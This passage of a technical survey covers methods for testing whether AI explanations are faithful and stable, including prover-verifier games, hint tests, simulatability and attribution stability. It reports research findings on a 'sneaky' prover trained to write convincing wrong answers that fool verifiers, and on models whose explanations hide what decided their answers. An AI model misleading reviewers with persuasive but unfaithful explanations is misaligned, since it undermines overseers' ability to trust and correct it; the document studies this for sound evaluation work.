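Over the rounds, the sneaky prover needed more and more training to find errors that fooled the verifier. More importantly, the contractors became faster and more accurate at judging the helpful prover's solutions, although no human took part in its training. By the end, these solutions were as easy to judge as the initial model's, and more of them were correct.

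The contractors also got worse at spotting the sneaky prover's errors, which became subtler. This suggests that errors that fool a small verifier also fool a person in a hurry, but the evidence comes from a pilot study that Kirchner and colleagues say may be flawed. The result also means that the training produces a model good at writing convincing wrong answers. That model could be a useful source of seeded errors, but a developer would not want to deploy it.

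The legible solutions were less accurate, a loss that Kirchner and colleagues call a legibility tax. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (Kim and Lee, 2026) reports the original result as 60% accuracy, compared with 80% for the model trained only for correctness. Kirchner and colleagues suspected that part of the loss came from using the same text both to find the answer and to justify it. They suggested that a second model could turn the first model's working into a readable proof.

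Kim and Lee trained a solver only for correctness and then froze it. A translator rewrites the solver's solutions for a small verifier and is penalized if it changes the final answer. A second, "sneaky" translator was trained to make wrong answers convincing. The solver answered 57.0% of the test problems correctly and the translator 56.9%, compared with 22.3% for a single prover trained in roughly the original way.

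The penalty should make the translator match the solver closely, so the close match is little evidence of legibility. Kim and Lee call a translation faithful if it keeps the solver's final answer, even if the reasoning is different. They ran no human study. The original method may also reduce performance less than the 22.3% suggests, because their single prover had no chance to reason before writing its proof, which they name as a possible cause of the low score.

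One of their samples shows why a human study is necessary. A library lent 42 books yesterday and three times as many today, and the question is how many it lent in total. After eight rounds, the translator calculates 42 × 3 = 126, then answers 168. The answer is correct, but the translator left out the last step, 42 + 126 = 168. The sneaky translator writes nearly the same steps and answers 126. The wrong solution looks better than the right one to a reader who checks only whether the answer follows from the steps.

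The translator also has to keep the solver's wrong answers, which were 43% of the total in this test. For those answers it writes a tidy justification of a mistake, and the system depends on the verifier to reject it. A pipeline that uses the translator should therefore keep the verifier too.

Ananthula and Kumarappan (2026), in *Decodable but Not Faithful*, found a more extreme gap between a training target and readable reasoning. They trained language models so that a verifier's result could be predicted from the models' internal activity as the models wrote an explanation. In a test on computer code, the predictions were right 98.6% of the time, but the explanations fluently described unrelated algorithms. The models were tiny by current standards, so larger ones may not fail this way.

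There is some evidence that newer models also trade legibility for accuracy. *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models* (Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito, 2026) tested 12 open models by giving their partial reasoning to much weaker models and measuring how often the weaker models reached the right answer. More accurate models tended to write less helpful reasoning, but the correlation was weak (−0.39). GPT-OSS-120B was the most accurate of the 12 and ranked eleventh for helpfulness. Kimi-K2-Thinking was also among the most accurate, but its reasoning was the most helpful, so the trade-off is not inevitable.

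## Testing whether an explanation is faithful

A paragraph of reasoning, a highlighted passage and a SHAP score can all misdescribe what the model did. A failed hardware check produces a trace to compare an explanation against, but a neural network does not, so the tester has to find something that should happen if the explanation is right and check whether it does. A builder would normally start with tests that need only a few extra runs of the model and leave those that need a specially prepared model or a separate predictor until later.

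### Removing the highlighted words

Suppose a classifier finds the clauses in a contract that set the governing law, and an explainer highlights the words that supposedly led to the label. A removal test deletes words and reruns the classifier. Let p(x) be the classifier's confidence in its original label on the full text x, and let r be the highlighted words. The two standard measures are:

comprehensiveness = p(x) − p(x without r)

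sufficiency = p(x) − p(r alone)

If the confidence is 0.90 on the full clause, 0.35 without the highlighted words and 0.80 with only those words, then:

comprehensiveness = 0.90 − 0.35 = 0.55

sufficiency = 0.90 − 0.80 = 0.10

A good highlight has a high comprehensiveness score, because the label depended on the highlighted words, and a low sufficiency score, because those words are almost enough to support the label on their own. This sufficiency is much weaker than the kind a neural-network verifier guarantees, because the test tries one altered input instead of every permitted one.

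An explainer can do well on both measures by highlighting everything. The highlighted words are then the full text, so the sufficiency score is a perfect 0. Removing them leaves no text, which might lower the confidence from 0.90 to 0.10, for a comprehensiveness of 0.80. So the tester should compare explainers at the same number of highlighted words, preferably at several lengths, and include random highlights as a baseline.

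Redundant evidence causes the opposite error, a low comprehensiveness score for a passage the classifier may have used. If the contract states the governing law twice and either statement is enough, deleting one might lower the confidence only from 0.90 to 0.88, which gives a comprehensiveness of 0.02. When both scores are low, the tester should look for a second passage and delete the two together.

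A more basic objection is that a clause missing a third of its words is unlike anything in the training data. The classifier's output on such text may be arbitrary, so part of the 0.55 fall could come from broken grammar. The random baseline gives a rough estimate of how much. If deleting the same number of random words lowers the confidence to 0.50, damage alone could account for 0.40 of the fall, leaving only 0.15 for the choice of words. This comparison is imperfect, because deleting "governed by the laws of" may damage the sentence more than deleting a few scattered adjectives.

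One way to test an explanation is to delete the highlighted words from every training and test document, train a new classifier on what is left, and compare its accuracy with that of a classifier trained after random deletions. Because the new classifier has learned from text with gaps, a fall in accuracy should reflect missing information rather than the unfamiliarity of the gaps.

But the result describes the new classifier. If the old one relied on "governed by" and the new one learns to use the clause's heading instead, accuracy barely falls and the phrase looks unimportant. The gaps can also reveal the label. If the explainer highlights four words in governing-law clauses and one word in all others, the new classifier can identify governing-law clauses just by counting gaps.

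Another reply is to keep the classifier and replace the words with natural alternatives. The tester has a language model fill each gap in several ways and averages the results:

replacement score = p(x) − average of p(x′) over the replaced texts x′

Replacement works badly if the language model puts the same information back, for instance by writing "construed under the laws of". The choice of replacement also determines what the tester learns. Changing "Delaware" to "New York" shows whether the state mattered, while swapping in a confidentiality clause shows whether the topic mattered. Replacement is usually better for a verification pipeline because it tests the model that the pipeline will run.

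### Scrambling the model

If an explanation describes a model, it should change when the model changes. Adebayo and colleagues used this idea in 2018 to test saliency maps, which colour the pixels of an image by their influence on the network's decision. The tester computes a map, replaces the network's trained weights with random numbers, erasing what the network learned, and computes the map again. Some popular methods still produced much the same map, which looked like an outline of the object in the image. Kim and colleagues cite this work as their reason for not trusting such tools.

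The test needs a measure of similarity, such as the rank correlation between the two sets of scores. A correlation of 0.95 after scrambling means the explainer has failed. A correlation near 0 means only that it has not failed, since random scores would also give a correlation near 0. The choice of measure matters too, because two maps can look alike to a person even when their scores are barely correlated.

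This test doesn't work directly on a language model that explains its own answers, because with scrambled weights the model would write gibberish. The nearest equivalent is to replace the explanation with one written by another model that gave the same answer. If the replacement works just as well, there is little reason to think the original contained anything specific to the model that wrote it.

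### Planting a reason

Neither of these tests compares the explanation with the true reason. To do that, the tester has to supply the reason. For the contract classifier, the tester could add the reference code "GL-7" to every Delaware contract in the training data. After training, the tester moves the code to a New York contract. If the classifier now answers "Delaware", the code is a cause of that answer, and an explainer that highlights the contract's governing-law clause is wrong. The tester has to move the code to check that the classifier uses it, because the classifier may have ignored it.

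With a language model, the tester can plant the reason in the prompt as a hint. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, used two kinds of hint. In one, a user asked whether the writer of a Reddit post had behaved badly and gave their own opinion. In the other, a multiple-choice question came with a cue, such as a claim that a Stanford professor favoured a certain answer.

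The researchers ran each prompt ten times with the hint and ten times without. They counted the hint as a cause if it raised the share of matching answers by at least 50 percentage points, and as irrelevant if it changed that share by at most 15 points. Every answer agreed with the hint, so the two groups of prompts differed only in whether the model would have given the same answer without the hint. They then asked the model why it had given its answer, and a model rater judged whether the explanation attributed the answer to the hint.

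The table shows how often it did. The trained versions had learned from thousands of explanations of other behaviours, none chosen for this test. Claude Opus 4.8 read the smaller model's conversations and explained them as an outsider.

| Explainer | User's opinion, a cause | User's opinion, irrelevant | Cue, a cause | Cue, irrelevant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 1% | 1% | 9% | 1% |
| Qwen3-8B, trained | 84% | 82% | 59% | 58% |
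| Qwen3.5-397B | 0% | 0% | 38% | 3% |
| Qwen3.5-397B, trained | 61% | 31% | 70% | 29% |
| Opus 4.8 | 100% | 100% | 90% | 43% |

Without training, both models almost never reported that the user's opinion had decided their verdict. The trained 8B model's apparent improvement came from a habit of mentioning hints, since it cited the hint about equally often whether or not the hint had mattered. Opus did the same with the user's opinion. Many hint tests need cases where the hint didn't matter, because without them an explainer that always cites the hint would score 100%.

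The wording of the question also strongly affects the response. When Karvonen and colleagues asked the untrained 8B model directly whether its answer would change without the hint, it answered yes at least 99% of the time, again regardless of the truth. Because the model hardly ever gives the hint as a reason unprompted and almost always agrees when someone suggests it, a reviewer can't use either response to determine whether the hint changed the answer.

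All these models ran with their reasoning mode off and explained their answers afterwards, so the percentages don't apply to reasoning that a model writes before it answers. Karvonen and colleagues also searched the output of reasoning models on ordinary prompts and found cases where the visible reasoning was unfaithful. A team that relies on written reasoning should test it separately.

In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) object that hint tests work only while models fall for hints, which better models do less often. They call this the vanishing signal problem. Karvonen and colleagues ran into a version of it. Because Qwen3.5-397B rarely gave a consistently wrong answer to the multiple-choice questions, they had to point the hints at random options, including the correct one. They still found 150 cases for each model and each kind of hint in which the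 hint changed the answer, so the signal had not vanished for these models.

### Predicting the model's next answer

Counterfactual simulatability doesn't require a planted cause. The tester changes the input and measures whether the explanation helps someone predict the model's new answer. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) describes a version for questions about a document, in which the document stays the same and the question changes. Let x be the original input, y the model's answer, e its explanation and x′ the changed input. A predictor P makes two predictions:

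without the explanation: P(x, y, x′)

with the explanation: P(x, y, e, x′)

For example, suppose a model answers that a buyer cannot transfer a contract because clause 9 requires the seller's consent. The model is then asked whether the buyer can transfer the contract to a subsidiary. Someone who knows that the model relied on clause 9 may predict its second answer better than someone who knows only that its first answer was no.

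Mayne and colleagues measure the improvement as a share of what was possible. If A₀ is the predictor's accuracy without the explanation and A₁ its accuracy with it, then:

normalised gain = (A₁ − A₀) / (1 − A₀)

If accuracy rises from A₀ = 80% to 86%, the gain is 6 percentage points and the normalised gain is 0.06 / (1 − 0.80) = 30%. A negative value means the explanations made the predictor less accurate. When A₀ is high, the denominator is small and the result becomes noisy.

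Mayne and colleagues tested 18 models, including members of the GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3 families. In six datasets, each model read a short profile of, for example, a patient or an employee, then made a yes-or-no prediction, such as whether the patient had heart disease, and explained it. A seventh dataset used moral dilemmas about whom a vehicle should hit. For most of the datasets, the changed input was another real profile that differed in one or two features, which avoids the damaged inputs that removal tests create. When the researchers tried an older method that edits one concept at a time, it produced medically inconsistent profiles of breast-cancer patients.

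Five language models acted as predictors on 7,000 pairs of inputs. The explanations raised the predictors' accuracy for all 18 models, by 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points (a normalised gain of 11% to 37%). The average gain was 43% on a diabetes dataset but only 6% on the moral dilemmas. The results were similar when the predictors read the models' reasoning instead of the explanations written for users.

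A perfect score is impossible because the models sometimes give different answers to the same question. For Qwen3-32B, a predictor that always chose the most likely answer would reach a normalised gain of only 78%. The measured gain was 36%, so randomness explains only part of the shortfall.

About 6% to 15% of the explanations were highly misleading, which Mayne and colleagues define as all five predictors getting the new answer wrong. In one moral dilemma, GPT-5.2 could do nothing and let four men die, or swerve and kill four women. It did nothing, and its explanation was that it would follow the principle of not taking active measures when the numbers were equal. When the researchers swapped the sexes, it swerved and killed the four men. Most of the misleading explanations were less dramatic. In the income task, they were more common when education or occupation changed, but no more common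 than usual when race or sex changed.

A good score also depends on choosing changes whose effects the explanation could help predict. Mayne and colleagues repeat an example from earlier work in which a model's explanation for why a hummingbird is heavier than a pea gives both weights. If the next question compares the pea with a dollar bill, even a perfectly faithful explanation can be no help, because the predictor has to know what weight the model would give for a dollar bill.

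People seem to gain less than models do. Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, had 28 people predict GPT-4's answers to yes-or-no questions that require general knowledge, such as whether Aristotle used a laptop. Participants saw one question with GPT-4's answer and guessed the model's answer to a follow-up question, first without an explanation and then with one. Accuracy rose from 61.4% to 63.4%. Average confidence rose much more, from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale.

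The 2-point gain is about 14 more correct guesses out of 700, which could easily be chance, and a normalised gain of about 5%. For a reviewer, the rise in confidence is more worrying, because the explanations made people surer without making them noticeably better at predicting. One participant read an explanation that compared mail carriers with workers in more dangerous jobs and concluded that the model would call police work dangerous. Hong and Roth use this as an example of a persuasive detail that did not determine the model's answer.

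The result depended on how the follow-up questions were written. Explanations raised people's accuracy by 6 points when the follow-up included extra background facts, and lowered it by 2 when GPT-3.5 had written the follow-up. Each type had only 100 guesses, so the differences are uncertain. When language models made the predictions, explanations raised the accuracy of a weaker model by about 30 points and of a stronger one by about 15. These models could decline to guess, so part of their gain may come from guessing more often. They agreed with the human participants' guesses only about 60% of the time, which is low for a yes-or-no question. A team that wants to know whether its reviewers can predict the model should therefore test the reviewers rather than use a language model in their place.

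The prompt can also inflate the score. One of the prompts in Hase and Potts (2026), *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, tells the model that a simulator will read its reasoning and try to predict its answers to changed questions, so it should include every important factor. It is sensible to include this instruction in a real pipeline, but if the pipeline omits it, the scored explanations will differ from the ones reviewers read.

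### Whether hint tests and simulatability measure the same thing

Models' explanations mostly leave out the cause of their answers on the hint tests, but the explanations of all 18 models are informative on Mayne and colleagues' test. The two studies used different models and tasks, though a single model could produce both results.

Suppose a model screens loan applications, and in a few cases the loan officer's stated opinion decides the result. The model's explanations list income and debt but never the officer's opinion. These explanations raise a predictor's accuracy on 100 changed applications from 80% to 87%, a normalised gain of 35%, which would be among the best in the study. The 13 remaining errors include every case in which the officer's opinion decided the result. The same explanations would score zero on a hint test about that opinion.

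Simulatability is an average over the changes the tester chose, so a rare but improper influence hardly affects it. Mayne and colleagues acknowledge that an average may not be enough where safety depends on the worst case. A hint test examines one influence in detail but doesn't test the others.

There is also some doubt about whether simulatability measures faithfulness at all. Mayne and colleagues replaced each model's explanation with one from a different family's model that had given the same answer. This swap takes the place of scrambling the weights.

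| Model family | Normalised gain, own explanation | Normalised gain, another model's explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 34.2% | 31.2% |
| Gemma 3 | 35.0% | 33.2% |
| GPT-5 | 35.9% | 31.7% |
| Claude 4.5 | 30.2% | 28.0% |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9% | 30.2% |

Mayne and colleagues found that a model's own explanation was better than another model's in every family, and they take this as evidence that models have some information about their own decisions that other models lack. But the other model's explanation produced 88% to 95% of the gain, even though that model had only the input and the target model's answer to work from. Most of the gain therefore comes from a reasonable account of why anyone would give that answer. Kim and colleagues raised the same concern about familiar tabular datasets, which also make up most of this benchmark.

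The small remainder is also in dispute. Karvonen and colleagues trained two models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, on identical data to predict how changes to a prompt would affect their own behaviour and each other's. Neither predicted itself better than the other model did. This makes private self-knowledge a weak basis for trusting an explanation, though it doesn't refute Mayne and colleagues' result, because the models were small and the task was different from writing explanations.

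A faithful explanation should usually improve predictions of a model's behaviour, but a generic explanation can improve them too. An engineer who wants to anticipate the model's behaviour may not care about the difference. A reviewer who worries about a particular influence, such as a colleague's opinion in the prompt, needs a test that deliberately plants that influence.

### Testing the tests

Metrics that all measure faithfulness should mostly agree on which explanations are faithful. *When Do Explanations Help In-Context Learning?* (Dhaini, Dejl and colleagues, 2026) compared two automated metrics on explanations that four language models wrote for their own answers, across six datasets. On average, the metrics disagreed on 50.4% of the explanations, about the same rate as if each label had been chosen by coin toss. Disagreement ranged from 36% to 67% across the combinations of model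 and dataset.

One of the metrics is an average of three scores:

- the share of questions generated from the explanation that the explanation can answer
- whether the model changes its answer when it reads a version of the explanation rewritten to support a different one
- whether the model notices that information is missing when the tester removes the words it had named as important

The other metric uses only a rewritten explanation. The original counts as faithful if the model switches to the answer that the rewritten one supports.

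Some of the disagreement comes from the cut-off. The three-part metric gives a score between 0 and 1, while the other gives a yes or no. To compare them, Dhaini and colleagues counted an explanation as faithful on the three-part metric if it scored at or above the 75th percentile for its model and dataset. This should label roughly a quarter of the explanations faithful. Yet the reported counts imply that at least 63% met the cut-off for one model on a set of maths problems, probably because many explanations tied at that score. The 50.4% disagreement rate therefore depends on the choice of cut-off as well as on the two metrics.

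A larger problem is that neither metric closely matches the definition of faithfulness. An invented explanation can still contain the answers to questions about it. And if a model switches its answer after reading a rewritten explanation, that shows that the model follows the text it is given, not that the original text described the original decision. A very suggestible model would get a perfect score for every explanation it wrote. Even complete agreement between the two metrics would therefore be poor evidence of faithfulness.

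Dhaini and colleagues recommend reporting the disagreement as uncertainty in the measurement. They also used each metric to pick example explanations for prompts. On the maths problems, picking with one metric raised average accuracy by 7.3 percentage points over picking at random, while picking with the other made almost no difference.

Planted reasons provide a known answer, but a method that succeeds on them may not work on behaviour that nobody planted. Karvonen and colleagues report that a method Hase and Potts tested improved results by 35 percentage points on hints but only 2 on more general benchmark questions.

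Karvonen and colleagues found a similar gap for tools that read a model's internal activity, such as the sparse autoencoders in Guo and colleagues' auditing example. In earlier studies, these tools clearly helped to uncover secrets or odd habits that researchers had trained models to hide. To test the tools on natural behaviour, Karvonen and colleagues built a system called CHIVE. It uses a language model to search a target model's responses to real user prompts for something unexpected, then run 5 to 15 experiments with edited prompts to find the cause.

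In one case, the target model Gemma-3-27B had to explain a short program containing a function `randomNum(max, min)`. It said that `randomNum(10, 2)` returns values from 2 to 9, but the real range is 2 to 11. It made this kind of mistake in 26 of 30 responses. When CHIVE renamed the parameters to `a` and `b`, the mistake appeared in 1 of 30. The original names had suggested a range that the code didn't implement.

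Experiments like this gave the researchers a set of edits with known effects. They asked Opus 4.8 to predict, with or without one of three tools, whether each edit would change the behaviour. None of the tools improved its predictions for either target model. The same was true when GPT-5.5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro made the predictions.

Karvonen and colleagues plausibly argue that the planted tests were easier because a planted secret shows up inside the model as a concept that appears nowhere in the prompt, so it stands out. In natural cases the cause is already in the prompt, and the reviewer needs to know which part of the prompt led to which behaviour. They checked how often one tool's output stated such a link, and found one for only 0.6% of the edits that had changed the behaviour. The comparison is limited because the predictor could not use the tools to alter the model, and because nobody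 knows how well a perfect tool would have done.

CHIVE costs roughly $1 to $2 per investigation with Opus, so a team can afford to build a small test set from its own pipeline's mistakes and use it to check its faithfulness metric before trusting it. For each mistake with a known cause, the team writes one explanation that names the cause and another that sounds equally good but names something the experiments ruled out. In the `randomNum` case, CHIVE's experiments ruled out the surrounding code because the mistake persisted when the function appeared alone. If the metric can't score "the parameter names were misleading" above "the surrounding code was confusing", the team should not use it to choose which explainer to deploy.

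## Testing whether an explanation is stable

A faithful explanation is of limited use if a second reviewer who opens the same case an hour later gets a different one. Engineers use "stable" to mean any of four separate properties, and an explainer can have one without the others.

| What the tester changes | What stays the same | What a different explanation may mean |
|---|---|---|
| The input, very slightly | Model, explainer, random seed | The explainer is oversensitive, or the model's own reasons changed |
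| The random seed | Model, input, method | The explainer took too few samples, or a language model worded its account by chance |
| The wording of the prompt | The meaning of the question | The explanation depends on phrasing |
| The explanation method | Model, input | The methods measure different things, or one is wrong |

### Small changes to the input

Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2018), in *On the Robustness of Interpretability Methods*, proposed a measure that later work builds on. Let e(x) be the list of feature scores that explains the decision on input x. The tester searches the close neighbourhood of x for the input x′ that gives the largest ratio:

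L(x) = largest value of ‖e(x) − e(x′)‖ / ‖x − x′‖

The bars stand for ordinary distance, and L(x) is the explainer's local Lipschitz constant. Suppose a loan model has two inputs, income and savings, both scaled from 0 to 1. An applicant at (0.40, 0.80) gets the explanation (0.50, 0.50). Raising income to 0.41 changes the explanation to (0.53, 0.46). The explanation moved by √(0.03² + 0.04²) = 0.05 and the input by 0.01, so the ratio is 5. No value of L is ideal for every purpose, and Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola use L only to compare explainers.

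In one example, the search started from a photograph of a bull mastiff and found an altered copy that looks the same to a person. The classifier gave the breed a probability of 0.7308 for one image and 0.7307 for the other, but the maps of important pixels were remarkably different. Such pairs may be rare, since the search looks for the worst case. However, adding random noise to a handwritten digit also changed the explanations a lot, while the classifier's confidence barely changed.

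*Rethinking Stability for Attribution-based Explanations* (Agarwal, Johnson and colleagues, 2022) objects that L(x) assumes the model treats x and x′ alike. A network can put both in the same class through different internal computations, in which case the explanation should change. The paper's relative measures divide the percentage change in the explanation by the change in the input, the network's internal representation, or its output scores. In the loan example, the two feature scores change by 6% and 8%, which combine to √(6² + 8²) = 10%. If the internal representation changes by 50% and the output score by 0.25, the measure is 0.10 / 0.50 = 0.2 relative to the representation and 0.10 / 0.25 = 0.4 relative to the output.

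| Measure | Change in explanation | Divided by | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local Lipschitz ratio | 0.05 | 0.01 (input) | 5 |
| Relative input stability | 10% | 2.5% (input) | 4 |
| Relative representation stability | 10% | 50% (internal representation) | 0.2 |
| Relative output stability | 10% | 0.25 (output score) | 0.4 |

Higher values mean less stability, despite the measures' names. As with L(x), the tester tries many neighbours and keeps the highest value. This explainer looks unstable if we consider only the change in the input, but the explanation changed much less than the network did. If the internal representation had changed by only 1%, the third result would be 10, and the explainer would be the more likely source of the instability.

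Agarwal and colleagues tested several attribution methods on credit, bail and income data and found none completely stable. SmoothGrad did best on the measures that account for the model's behaviour, by 12.7% on average. This is unsurprising because SmoothGrad averages its scores over noisy copies of the input. The result doesn't show that SmoothGrad is more faithful.

### Why stability alone proves little

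An explainer that gives "income" as the reason for every applicant has a Lipschitz constant of 0, the best possible score. The relative measures also give it a 0, because zero divided by any nonzero number is zero. *From Human Explanation to Model Interpretability* (2021) therefore treats a very small constant as a sign that the explanation doesn't respond enough to the input.

A faithful explainer can also do very badly on a stability test. Suppose a lender's model judges applicants with a debt ratio below 0.40 by their income and everyone else by their repayment history. Two applicants have good incomes and good histories, and their debt ratios are 0.399 and 0.401. The model approves both, but for different reasons, so the correct scores for income and history switch from (1, 0) to (0, 1). The explanation changes by 1.41 and the input by 0.002, a ratio of about 707.

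Whether a reviewer wants to see that switch depends on the job. If a classifier relies partly on background noise, Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola think an engineer debugging it probably needs to see the noise in the explanation, while someone trying to understand the underlying phenomenon needs the parts that the model uses consistently. Some of the instability may also come from the model. In *Analyzing Explainer Robustness via Probabilistic Lipschitzness of Prediction Functions*, Khan, Hill and colleagues (2022) prove lower bounds on how often similar inputs get similar explanations from SHAP and other methods. These bounds depend on how smooth the model is, so a team with unstable explanations might do better to retrain the model than to replace the explainer.

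### Reruns with another seed

An exact SHAP calculation covers every combination of features, which is 128 for seven features and over a million for twenty. Most tools therefore sample the combinations, and a new random seed gives a new sample. If debt scores 0.31 and age 0.30 in one run, they might score 0.29 and 0.31 in the next. The scores have hardly changed, but a reviewer who sees only a ranked list will now see age at the top instead of debt.

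*Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (2026) found substantial variation of this kind across several datasets and types of model, even when the model was confident, as in its example of an adverse credit decision. The paper varies the training seed and the explainer seed separately, which is worth copying because the two sources of variation need different remedies. More samples will reduce the explainer's noise. But two training runs can produce equally accurate models that work differently inside, and then their explanations may correctly differ. To measure this second effect, *Sensivity of LLMs' Explanations to the Training Randomness* (2026) correlates each model's explanation with the average explanation from the other equivalent models.

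Seed noise can also spoil the Lipschitz test. If a rerun on the same input moves the explanation by 0.02, an input change of 0.01 can give a ratio of 2 even when the change had no effect. The tester should fix the seed or measure the rerun noise first.

### What a stability certificate guarantees

Some recent methods offer a guarantee instead of a measurement, but the best-documented one concerns yet another property. In *Probabilistic Stability Guarantees for Feature Attributions*, Jin, Xue and colleagues (2025) examine whether the model's decision stays the same when a few more features are added to those in the explanation. In their opening example, LIME, a popular attribution method, selects parts of a photograph that are enough for a classifier to recognize a loggerhead turtle. Adding three more patches changes the classifier's answer to "coral reef".

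An explanation is "hard stable" at radius r if no addition of up to r features changes the decision. Proving this by brute force is expensive. Their images have 196 patches, and the explanation consists of the top 25%, or 49. There are about 530,000 ways to add up to three of the other 147. Jin and colleagues therefore estimate a stability rate, the share of these additions that leave the decision unchanged, from a random sample. To be within ε of the true rate with probability at least 1 − δ, the number of samples N must satisfy

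N ≥ ln(2/δ) / (2ε²)

With ε and δ both at 0.1, N is 150. If 141 of the 150 samples keep the decision, the estimate is 94%, and the true rate is at least 84% with 90% confidence. The number of samples doesn't depend on the size of the image or the kind of model, but reducing ε to 0.01 takes about 15,000 runs for a single explanation.

When every sample keeps the decision, a shorter test is enough:

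N ≥ ln δ / ln(1 − ε)

This needs only 22 samples at the same settings. Jin and colleagues call it certifying hard stability, but that name overstates the result, which shows with 90% confidence that at most 10% of additions change the decision. For three patches, that 10% could still be about 53,000 additions. They acknowledge that a statistical certificate may not be enough where an adversary picks the change.

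The rate is also a poor measure of small additions. About 98% of the ways to add up to three patches add exactly three, so a single patch that flips the decision by itself has little effect on the rate. A tester can find such patches by adding each of the 147 patches alone, which takes fewer runs than the sample of 150 and leaves no statistical uncertainty. The definition also compares the enlarged explanation with the original explanation, not with the full image. A set of background patches that the model consistently classifies as "coral reef" would count as stable, so the tester must first check that the highlighted patches give the same answer as the full image.

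The older certification method, MuS, gives an absolute guarantee, but for a smoothed model that averages its predictions over copies of the input with features dropped at random. If λ is the chance of keeping each feature, then

certified radius = (top class's probability − runner-up's probability) / 2λ

At λ = 0.25, the radius cannot exceed 2, and a lead of 0.6 certifies only one added patch. Lowering λ extends the radius but makes the model less accurate. Sampling doesn't require smoothing, but Jin and colleagues found that smoothing that keeps at least half the features often improved stability with little loss of accuracy. Their experiment used 32 runs for each smoothed prediction, so 150 samples would take 4,800 runs.

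In tests on 2,000 images, LIME and SHAP had higher stability rates than the gradient-based methods, and all of them beat random highlights. On a text classifier, the stability rate barely distinguished the methods, so it would not help much in choosing an explainer for contracts.

*Pixel-level Certified Explanations via Randomized Smoothing* (2025) comes closer to the original question because it certifies the attribution map itself. It treats the map as a labelling of pixels and uses random noise to certify which labels would stay the same under any sufficiently small change to the image. The guarantee again applies only to a smoothed version of the map.

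### Comparing written explanations claim by claim

Two runs of a language model almost never produce the same text, so a tester has to decide which differences matter. Text similarity is a poor measure because sentences with opposite meanings, such as "the buyer may transfer the contract" and "the buyer may not transfer the contract", can share nearly every word. A better method is to split each explanation into separate claims, match claims with the same meaning, and mark contradictions. Suppose one run makes three claims, another makes four, and two pairs match. The standard overlap score, F1, is twice the number of matches divided by the total number of claims, which here is 4/7, or about 57%.

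*From Judgments to Issues* reports this kind of comparison for two runs that listed the legal issues in court judgments. The runs shared 63 issues (an F1 of 78.3%), which implies that about 35 issues appeared in only one run. The invented citations also differed between the runs, so a check that removes them would make the runs look more alike.

Consistency depends heavily on the question. *Large Language Models as Supervised Extraction Assistants* (2026) put the same 44 questions about one paper to DeepSeek eight times. The answers had an average similarity of 0.664, where 1 means identical text, but answers to factual questions, such as the publication reference, reached 0.921. An explanation of why a model decided something is more like an answer to an open-ended question.

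Average scores can also vary between runs. *Verifiable by Construction* (2026), which tests whether language models support clinical claims with verbatim quotes, ran each model three times on the same questions. GPT-5.4 mini's overall claim-level score was 60.3%, then 68.8%, then 66.7%. A team comparing two prompts with one run each could easily mistake a difference of that size for an improvement.

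The strongest stability result, from *NEURON* (2026), relies on a narrow definition of stability. A language model turned SHAP scores into clinical narratives 30 times, and the set of factors it mentioned was essentially unchanged. This measure would miss a narrative that reversed a factor's effect, because the factor would still be mentioned. *MEDEQUALQA* (2025) suggests finer categories. It changed only the pronouns in medical cases and sorted the differences in reasoning by type, such as a new decisive symptom, a different order of priorities, an added or missing diagnostic step, or a change of tone. A new decisive symptom makes it a different explanation, while a reviewer can usually ignore a change of tone.

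To tell whether rewording a prompt changes an explanation, a team first needs to know how much the explanation varies when the same prompt is rerun. If repeated runs of one prompt share 80% of their claims and runs of reworded prompts share 78%, the wording hardly matters, but it does matter if the reworded prompts share only 50%. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026) tests verdicts on moral scenarios this way, first rerunning identical prompts and then editing them. GPT-4.1 rarely changed its verdict between identical runs, and DeepSeek did so more often. In all four models tested, edits to the prompt flipped the verdict more often in scenarios where it already varied more between identical runs. A team can therefore use a few reruns to choose which cases to reword.

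*Can we trust LLM Self-Explanations for Entity Resolution?* (2026) had models decide whether two records describe the same thing and explain the decision under different prompts. Counterfactual explanations, which describe a change that would reverse the decision, often disagreed for the same prediction. Explanations can also change when the language model changes. *Necessary or Sufficient?* (2026) asked several models for the three features behind their decisions, and the average overlap between two models was 0.676 on one task and 0.729 on another. Even models that named the same features could rank them differently.

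### When attribution methods disagree

Attribution methods disagree with one another even when the model and input are fixed and seed noise is low. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists for *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, and 21 said they had often encountered such disagreements at work. The data scientists cared about which features ranked highest, their order and their signs, and almost all thought the raw scores of different methods were not comparable.

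Krishna and colleagues turned these concerns into six measures. Suppose LIME's top three features for a defendant's high risk score are prior crimes, age and time in jail, and SHAP's are prior crimes, time in jail and sex. Feature agreement is 2/3, because the lists share two features. Rank agreement is 1/3, because only prior crimes has the same position in both.

On a news classifier, most pairs of explanation methods had a rank agreement below 0.1 for the top 11 words. Agreement looked better on a dataset of criminal defendants, but the measure compared the top five of only seven features. Any two sets of five out of seven share at least three, so feature agreement can't fall below 0.6. The unit of explanation may also matter. LIME and SHAP had a rank correlation of 0.90 when they scored whole regions of an image, while two gradient methods that scored single pixels had a correlation of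 0.001.

In some of these disagreements, both methods are right. Suppose a loan score rises with income up to a cap, and the applicant earns more than the cap. A gradient method measures the effect of a tiny change in income, so it gives income a score of 0. SHAP compares the applicant with a typical one and gives income a high score. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) argues that a disagreement is informative only if the methods share choices such as the baseline for comparison and the way they perturb the input. It recommends checking first that both methods explain the same output and use the same features.

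Practitioners mostly don't work this way. Krishna and colleagues showed 25 people from universities and companies pairs of conflicting explanations and asked which they would rely on. Participants picked KernelSHAP, a common version of SHAP, in 66.7% of the disagreements that included it, and Gradient×Input in only 7.0%. About a third of their reasons concerned the method's theory or publication date, and another third were that one explanation matched intuition better, which is a test of plausibility. One participant noticed that Gradient×Input gave weight only to age and race, which could be a sign of biased data. A reviewer who prefers the more intuitive explanation may dismiss such a warning.

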